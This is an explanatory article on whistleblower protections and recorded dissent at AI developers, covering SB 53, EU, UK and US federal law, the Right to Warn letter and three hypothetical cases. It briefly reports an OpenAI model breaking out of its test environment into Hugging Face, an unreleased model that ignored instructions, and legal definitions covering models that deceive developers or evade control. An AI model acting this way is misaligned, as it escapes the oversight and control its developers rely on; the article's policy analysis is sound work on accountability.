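# Protected safety reporting and recorded dissent at AI companies

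## Reporting a danger and disagreeing with a decision

Companies that build advanced AI models test them in private before release, so their own employees are often the first people able to notice that a model is dangerous. Protected safety reporting covers the laws, company procedures and contract terms that let those employees report a danger without losing their jobs or their shares. Recorded dissent is a separate practice in which a researcher who thinks colleagues have misjudged the evidence writes down the disagreement. The company keeps it with the decision so that a director or regulator who later reads the decision also reads the objection.

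A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The term covers an engineer who writes to her own company's compliance team as well as one who goes to a regulator. It is a poor fit for a scientist who has seen nothing improper but thinks a decision is wrong.

### What staff can see

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in the life of a model. During research, staff train and test it in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. People outside the company get access only at the third stage, external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 after finding that it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits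 Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Staff could observe this behaviour directly, while people outside the company depended on what it chose to announce.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the governance of internal deployment, lists what outsiders may not know about an internally deployed system: what it can do, whether its abilities have just jumped, who may use it, how dangerous it is and who oversees it. This matters because a major internal deployment that the developer never announced could account for a disproportionate share of the risk the developer poses, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out.

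Outsiders learn more about a model when it is released, but they still see less than employees can. With a new model, a developer usually publishes a system card that summarises the tests and safeguards. Employees may also see the transcripts, failed runs, tests dropped for lack of time, and comments in which a colleague objected. The research record consists of these logs, test results, reviews, memos and reports, which show what the company found and how it reached a decision. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, most of what anyone learns about developers' practices is what developers choose to disclose. The report cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers, whose average scores were 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about the measures taken against them.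 Those scores are two years old, and they measure how much companies made public, not whether it was accurate.

Independent evaluators see more than the public does, but often only briefly, whereas an employee may have had years of access. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, six days' access to its offices, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

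Large developers divide work among teams, so no employee sees everything, and an engineer who finds no record of a test may be looking in the wrong place. Any sensible reporting procedure has to allow for people who raise a concern honestly but are mistaken.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards they require. The developer usually names areas of danger, such as cyberattacks, and describes an alarming level of capability in each. It then commits to testing for that level and to having certain protections in place if a model reaches it. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for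 cybersecurity.

Disagreements arise when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to count. At OpenAI, that decision may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The decision can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

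As her title indicates, the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. A developer can change its own framework or depart from it, though the legal consequences of departing from it are uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues gave almost exactly this example in June 2025, writing that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may clearly create a risk and still violate no existing law. Later statutes have changed this in some places, but the distinction between breaking a promise and breaking the law remains fundamental.

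### Four ways to speak up

An employee worried about a model has four options, which differ in who has to listen and what that person has to do next.

Most concerns are raised in ordinary work and go no further. A researcher questions a result in a meeting or comments on a draft. OpenAI's research leaders, defending the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, said that "Safety and research debates happen every day at OpenAI", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. This is the company's description of itself, but it is plausible, since technical work depends on argument. However, nobody is obliged to answer a concern raised informally, and six months later there may be no record of it.

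A formal report goes through an internal channel, such as a compliance team, a hotline or a board committee. The recipient should log it and decide whether to investigate. The reporter usually wants protection from retaliation, which is any adverse treatment of a person for reporting a concern or refusing to take part in wrongdoing. Retaliation can include dismissal, a poor review or quiet removal from a project. One protection is confidentiality, which means the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from others. Anonymity is stronger because the recipient does not know the name. Companies sometimes use the two words interchangeably, which can mislead a reporter about the risk she is taking.

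Dissent is a reasoned disagreement with a decision or finding, and it need not allege that anyone broke a rule. To record it, the dissenter writes down what she disputes and why, those responsible for the decision reply, and the company files both with the decision as a dissent record. The dissenter normally signs the record because her argument draws on her expertise and her colleagues need to be able to question her.

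The remaining option is to go outside the company. An external channel leads to a public authority, such as a regulator, prosecutor or legislator. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press or the public. Lawyers treat these routes very differently, and a statement that is lawful to make to an agency can be a breach of contract when made to a newspaper. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, protection tends to depend on whether the report concerns a qualifying topic and whether the person follows the established reporting protocol.

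People often do several of these in turn. For example, an engineer might ask a question, get no answer, file a report and only then write to a regulator.

### Three invented cases

Three hypothetical situations at an imaginary AI developer will help to keep the procedures apart.

An AI developer promised in its safety framework to test, before every major release, whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. After a release, an engineer checks the files and finds no results, because nobody ran the test. She does not know whether a manager forgot it, waived it or hid the omission from the board.

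**The disputed threshold.** A panel reviews a new model's performance on cyberattack exercises. One reviewer thinks the results show a dangerous capability, because the model failed mostly for lack of simple tools that an attacker would supply. The majority thinks the failures reflect real limits in the model's ability and that it falls below the threshold. Everyone has read the same results, and nobody is hiding anything.

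A researcher notices that an inexpensive change in training has made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its actions. OpenAI and others rely on such reasoning to detect unsafe behaviour, so the loss would be serious at a company with similar monitoring. But the imaginary developer's framework does not cover this, and the change breaks no law or policy.

### Where each procedure fails

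When a channel for investigating misconduct receives an allegation, an investigator establishes what happened, compares it with a rule, and decides whether the allegation is substantiated. This process suits the skipped test well, because someone with authority to search the files and interview the manager can find out whether the results exist.

If the disputed threshold went through the same channel, the investigator would have no hidden event or culprit to find. She, probably a lawyer or a compliance officer, would have to decide whether a model's failures on hacking exercises came from missing tools, which is the point on which the specialists disagree. She would most likely report that the panel followed its procedure and close the case as unsubstantiated. A later reader could easily conclude that someone had examined the reviewer's scientific argument and found it wrong.

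Secrecy protects a person who reports misconduct, but it does further harm when the reviewer is disagreeing with a decision. She needs to hear the best reply to her argument and answer it, which she cannot do through an intermediary who is concealing her name. On a panel of five, her colleagues would guess who she was anyway. A misconduct complaint also treats colleagues as suspects for reading a graph differently. People who have to keep working together will be reluctant to file one, so the disagreement may go unrecorded.

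A dissent procedure has the opposite limits. It works when both sides have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Suppose the manager in the skipped-test case did hide the omission. A dissent memo would go to the decision-makers, perhaps to the manager himself. It would warn him that someone had noticed, and he would write the official reply. The procedure neither lets the engineer demand documents nor protects her identity. And if a manager successfully hides a skipped test, nobody else can object, because they believe the test took place.

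A danger that breaks no rule doesn't fit well under either protected reporting or recorded dissent. An investigator would look for a breach and find none. A dissent needs a decision to object to, and there may have been only a training change that nobody thought worth a meeting. The researcher needs someone with the authority to make a new rule or stop the change. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports, borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. With broader protection, more reports will be mistaken or trivial, and somebody has to read them.

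### The Right to Warn letter

Staff of the leading AI labs first jointly demanded protection of this kind on 4 June 2024, in an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter came after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the team on controlling highly capable future systems. VentureBeat noted that only a week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members.

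Thirteen people signed. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them was still there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the text.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, have only weak duties to tell governments, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were therefore among the few who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone but the employer. Ordinary whistleblower law did not fill the gap, they wrote, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.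 That is the danger without a rule. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which present and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
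3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let those people raise such concerns with the same recipients or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle concerns non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company even when it reveals no secrets. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that OpenAI had used such clauses in its exit agreements but said it had reversed the policy.

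The fourth went furthest, but the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. The letter contains no test of when a process is adequate or when it has failed, and an employee and her employer will tend to disagree about this just when she is deciding whether to speak out.

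OpenAI responded that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. A hotline meets at most part of the second principle, because the signatories wanted anonymity that an employee could verify and recipients outside the company's control. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, told TechTarget that employers need not wait for legislation and could commit in contracts to zero tolerance of retaliation.

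The letter's four principles cover who may raise a concern, with whom, and without what penalty. None would require a company to answer a concern or to keep it with the decision it was about. A company could follow all four and still release the model in the disputed-threshold example without keeping the reviewer's objection on file.

### Exit and voice

An employee who raises a concern without result can resign. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the customers who would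 have complained the most had switched to lorries, and the railways, which could draw on public money, had little reason to improve.

Resignation can work the same way at an AI developer. The people most disturbed by a result are often those who understand it best, and when they leave, the company loses its most competent critics. If the reviewer in the disputed threshold case resigns, the next panel may well be unanimous. She also loses access to the research record. A safety researcher who left OpenAI at the beginning of July 2026 would have had no inside knowledge of the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra or the revision of the Preparedness Framework, all of which came in the next seven weeks. Her knowledge of the company as it was when she left would become less and less useful for judging the next release.

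Resigning can be a way to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were "gaming with our lives", The Straits Times reported. David Robinson, a senior figure in OpenAI's safety work, left the same month and published a sharp criticism of the company in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News. Both reached people an internal memo would never have reached. Hirschman thought that voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, and a company that fears losing its best researchers has a reason to listen to them.

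He did not idealize staying, either. Discussing the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War, he drew on the observation that their colleagues had tamed them by giving them the role of official doubter. The doubter spoke, everyone felt that the other side had been heard, and the policy continued unchanged. A researcher who stays at her company keeps her access to the evidence, but that does little good unless someone with the power to change the decision has to read her objection and answer it.

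## Which disclosures the law protects

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what they report, how sure they are of it and whom they tell. A disclosure can meet most of these conditions and still be unprotected. For example, a law that covers only employees does not protect a contractor who has good evidence of a crime. When a disclosure is protected, the value of that protection depends on the remedy available if the employer retaliates anyway.

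In the United States, no single statute covers private-sector workers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a mix of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food, state statutes, and rules made by judges. The judge-made rules usually bar an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy, but even lawyers find it hard to predict whether a court will apply them to a given report. Most developers of the largest models are headquartered in California, so that state's statutes matter most.

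### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers every employee in the state. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

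*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, quotes the section's ban on retaliation. The ban applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Without those words, an employer could argue that a safety tester who reported a bad result was only doing her job and so was not protected. The section also forbids retaliation against someone the employer merely suspects has reported or is about to report.

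The "reasonable cause to believe" standard allows for honest mistakes. An engineer who finds no record of a biological weapons test and reports that it was skipped can be protected even if another team ran it, provided her belief was reasonable given what she knew.

The section protects employees who report violations of law, which leaves two large gaps. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that are still legal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The section therefore does not protect some of the people best placed to find a dangerous flaw when they report it.

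### What SB 53 added

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million counts as "large" and has more duties. An employee may not easily be able to tell whether the law covers her employer, because companies do not always publish the size of their training runs. Based on public information in January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That same month, Kodama and Chen also named Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and EU rules govern.

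SB 53 helps whistleblowers by creating new legal duties. Breaking any of them violates state law, so every employee can report it under section 1102.5. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI considers this the Act's main success because employees can now correct a company's public claims about its framework, although only by telling an authority or someone inside the company.

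The other change lets staff report a danger even if no one has broken a law, but it applies only to a "covered employee", which the Act defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and harm from the theft of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

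The law could be read broadly to cover everyone who works on information security, because they all help prevent theft of the model weights, or narrowly to cover only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. Until then, a researcher who studies model reasoning but is not on the safety team cannot be certain whether she is covered.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

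- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

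LawAI criticises the threshold because an employee can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure would harm. Taken literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a model that might kill hundreds of people in unconnected incidents. It also excludes a cyberattack of any size if a human directs the model. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was closer to what the Act describes, since OpenAI's agents carried it out themselves. But an employee who had foreseen it could have relied on this part of the Act only if she had grounds to expect losses above $1 billion or dozens of casualties.

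A covered employee may report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, her superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the matter. The Act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The Act also does not expressly protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

A large frontier developer must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the reporter on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. These intervals give a reporter some way to notice if nothing is happening. However, she needs only good faith to use the process, but must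 have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If her suspicion is sincere but poorly founded and the company works out who she is, she may have been entitled to send the report but have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her for it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover her legal fees if she wins, and ask for an injunction to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge deciding on the injunction must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. At trial, if she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. Because $10,000 is only 0.002% of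 annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the main deterrent is a lawsuit, which the employee must be willing to bring.

An early draft of SB 53 would also have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and LawAI considered the range of people it covered close to ideal. A later California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments.

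### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, board members, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI considers California's lack of such a rule a real deterrent to reporting, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

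The Directive covers only certain fields of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds infringements of that Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the protection is enforceable from August 2026 for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer employed in San Francisco could therefore report to an EU authority about a model sold in Europe and still have to rely on Californian law if her manager dismisses her.

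The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while respecting its letter, so it can cover a company performing a required test so badly that it reveals nothing. She can report to a public authority without first telling her employer. She can go to the press if the authority takes no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. National laws must give her interim relief and full compensation for the harm she suffers.

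The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so unsafe conduct is often also a breach of the Act. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives an authority information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to think it true. The promise applies even if no law has been broken, but an employee who relies on it alone is in a weaker position than one who can bring a claim under the Directive.

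### The United Kingdom

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 matters more for AI than the size of the British industry would suggest, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Section 43B protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrong, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to any individual's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. A worker can therefore be protected for reporting a danger to one person even if no company has broken a law.

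The danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal read the word the same way for danger, it would exclude many of the risks that worry AI researchers. A researcher who thinks a release has a 2% chance of killing thousands of people has a strong reason to warn someone, but that danger would not count as "likely". She would do better to describe a legal duty that the company is failing to meet, if she can find one.

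Workers can report to their employer, to a lawyer, or to a "prescribed person", an official body the government has listed for the subject. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so a worker has to fit her concern to the remit of an existing body, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data. The Act also protects disclosure to the press, but under stricter conditions. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, going public must be reasonable, and she must normally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. Dismissing a worker because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, and a tribunal can award uncapped compensation.

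### Why US securities law helps only in part

Congress passed whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the banking crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of publicly traded companies, and of their contractors, who report fraud or breaches of securities rules, including to a supervisor. Dodd-Frank has stronger remedies, including double back pay, and pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties.

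In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, said the company had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management, but he had not told the SEC. Under the ruling, an employee who is fired for raising a securities concern only with her compliance team has no Dodd-Frank claim. This gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before their company has had a chance to fix the problem.

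The subject matter of a disclosure is a bigger obstacle at AI companies. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon does not by itself break securities law, but the company may break it by telling investors that it tests every model for this risk when it does not. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI. An AI safety employee can sometimes present a safety problem as a misleading statement to investors, but she then has to argue about what investors were told, even though her concern is what the model can do.

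### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and has two categories of reportable matter.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign power, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A person who reasonably believes they have found either one may report it to a regulator, law enforcement, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can deal with the problem. The list does not include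 the press, but it does cover internal reports, so someone in Somers's position would have protection for one.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) regard the danger standard as the bill's defining feature. They argue that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The bill is much broader than SB 53 on this point.

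However, the wording is slightly narrower than their account suggests, because an AI violation requires both a danger and a failure to respond to it. A researcher who emails a regulator the day after discovering a hazard may have to explain why she already thought the company's response inadequate. Her safest course would be to tell her employer first and keep a copy of any reply. Congress could remove this difficulty by protecting reports of the danger alone.

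Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If 180 days passed without a final decision, she could go to federal court for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill sets time limits of six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, with a maximum of ten years. An employer could not make her sign these rights away. The bill offers no financial reward for information.

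The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in favour of it to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In late September Grassley asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Senate. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats there, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

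### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, sooner than SB 53 does, but has no whistleblower chapter like California's. Whistleblowers in New York depend on the state's general labour law, which is better than California's for this purpose because it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without requiring a minimum number of casualties.

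The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* records that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Employees there can already use the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects those who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This means an employee in Chicago can be protected when reporting a lawful but dangerous AI project, while an employee in San Francisco has to be a covered employee and expect a catastrophe.

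Federal pre-emption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The order did not itself displace state laws, and SB 53 stayed in force. The administration has also opposed new state laws. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue failed in the state senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

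Congress could override state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) presents the draft as turning the leading state protections for whistleblowers into national standards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office also said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

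The two sponsors later split the draft, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) of that bill would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's account of the section does not mention retaliation, but the section could still weaken SB 53's protections, because many of them depend on those duties. If California can no longer require a company to follow its framework, an employee who reports that the company ignored the framework is no longer reporting a violation of state law.

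Whistleblower groups raised this objection in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). They support Grassley's bill but oppose any deal that trades it for pre-emption, because employees would have fewer violations to report and less hope that anyone would act. The loss would be smaller if Congress imposed duties as demanding as the state ones they replaced. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes, so a Californian employee could report a breach of the new federal duty instead. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier safety, but still judges the draft harmful on balance because it pre-empts so much.

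Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. Her revision of 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. If Congress passed that version, SB 53's protections would probably survive.

### The authorities that receive reports

A protected report still has to reach someone who can act on it. Covered employees may make reports under SB 53 through the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which passes calls to the agency responsible for the subject. If an employee reports that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the employee reports a catastrophic risk but no violation, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene.

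The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, must also give the public a way to report incidents. It must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, and it has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not require either office to guarantee a reporter confidentiality or anonymity. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports with identifying details removed. The first summary will provide an official count of how often staff have used the new law, but it will not count those who decided against reporting.

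The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People can report without giving their names and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission can investigate developers of these models and, since August 2026, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In most cases, the Directive did not protect people who used the tool before August 2026.

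### The three invented cases

The table applies each law to the three situations at the imaginary developer: the biological weapons test that nobody ran, the panel that disagreed about cyberattack results, and the training change that made the model's written reasoning less reliable. The answers are based on the wording of the statutes, and a court could decide several of them differently.

| Law | Skipped test | Disputed threshold | Danger that breaks no rule |
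|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected if the company is a large frontier developer, because it broke its own framework | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53, covered employees only | Protected on the same condition | Probably not protected, because a human attacker would direct the model | Protected only if she can link the change to a catastrophic loss of control |
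| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably protected, as a failure to evaluate the model | Protected only if the assessment was poor enough to breach the Act | Protected only if the company neglected a duty to assess or reduce the risk |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected if she reasonably sees a likely danger or a broken legal duty | Protected if she reasonably believes that people are likely to be harmed | Doubtful, because the harm may be severe but improbable |
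| US securities law | Protected only if the company misled investors about testing | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Proposed federal Act | Protected if a specific danger went unaddressed | Protected if she reasonably thinks the company's response inadequate | Protected once the company has failed to respond to a specific danger |

The engineer with the skipped test has the strongest protection, but in California it depends on the size of her employer. The reviewer on the panel has few options under current American law. She would struggle to show that her colleagues broke a rule by interpreting the results differently. SB 53 does not cover the risk she describes, because it involves an attacker who supplies the missing tools and directs the attack. The proposed federal Act would help her more than any current American law, although the company would argue that it responded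 appropriately by holding a panel and considering her argument.

### Should the law protect reports of broken company policy?

An employee in California can report the skipped test because the Legislature gave companies' own promises legal force. A large frontier developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it is breaking the law, and any of its employees can tell the authorities. Only the staff can see whether the company keeps its promises, so those promises are worth little if employees cannot safely report that they were broken. The employee also does not have to argue about how dangerous the model is, because she only needs to compare what the company did with what it wrote.

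The objection is that companies will promise less. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to subjects such as risk thresholds, outside testing and cybersecurity, but sets almost no minimum standards for them. A company that writes "we will test every major release for biological risk" can incur a $1 million penalty if a manager forgets to have a release tested. If its lawyers change the sentence to "we test for biological risk where appropriate", the same omission may not violate the framework, and the engineer who reports it may lose her protection. The most cautious companies would gain the most from this change because they have promised the most.

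This is a serious drawback, and SB 53 only partly addresses it. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it drops a promise, but not which promises it considered and left out of its first draft.

Lawmakers could protect employees who tell a regulator that their company broke a promise, without fining the company for the breach itself. The company would then have less reason to weaken its policy, although the regulator might be able to do little with the report. A better answer is to set a legal minimum that companies cannot lower. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Secretary of Commerce make rules on the minimum quality of safety plans. Companies would then gain much less from vague drafting, and the law could protect reports about promises above the minimum with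 less risk that companies weaken their policies in response.

### The trade-secret objection

Companies also worry that a broad whistleblower law would expose their secrets, an objection LawAI takes seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could hire an engineer who hands over the model's weights or training methods and claims to be raising a safety concern. Developers would invest less in research that rivals could easily copy. Disclosures could also endanger the public, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon might help someone make one.

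The usual response to companies' fears of leaked secrets is to limit who may receive the information. A regulator can examine a secret without passing it to a competitor, and LawAI suggests that the law could address these fears by protecting only reports to a designated office equipped to keep them secure. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the Attorney General to strongly consider trade secrets and security before forwarding them to other parts of government. The Right to Warn signatories also accepted that people who raise concerns should protect trade secrets.

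Federal law has followed this approach since 2016. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is immune from civil and criminal liability if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This should cover an engineer who shows the Attorney General that her employer broke its framework. The immunity is much less suited to reports of a danger that breaks no law. The researcher worried about the training change might have to reveal the training method to explain the problem, and she would have no violation to point to. SB 53 may stop her employer from dismissing her for the disclosure if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic, but the federal immunity does not clearly extend to her. A federal whistleblower law that protects reports of danger should extend the immunity to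 those reports if they are made in confidence to an authority.

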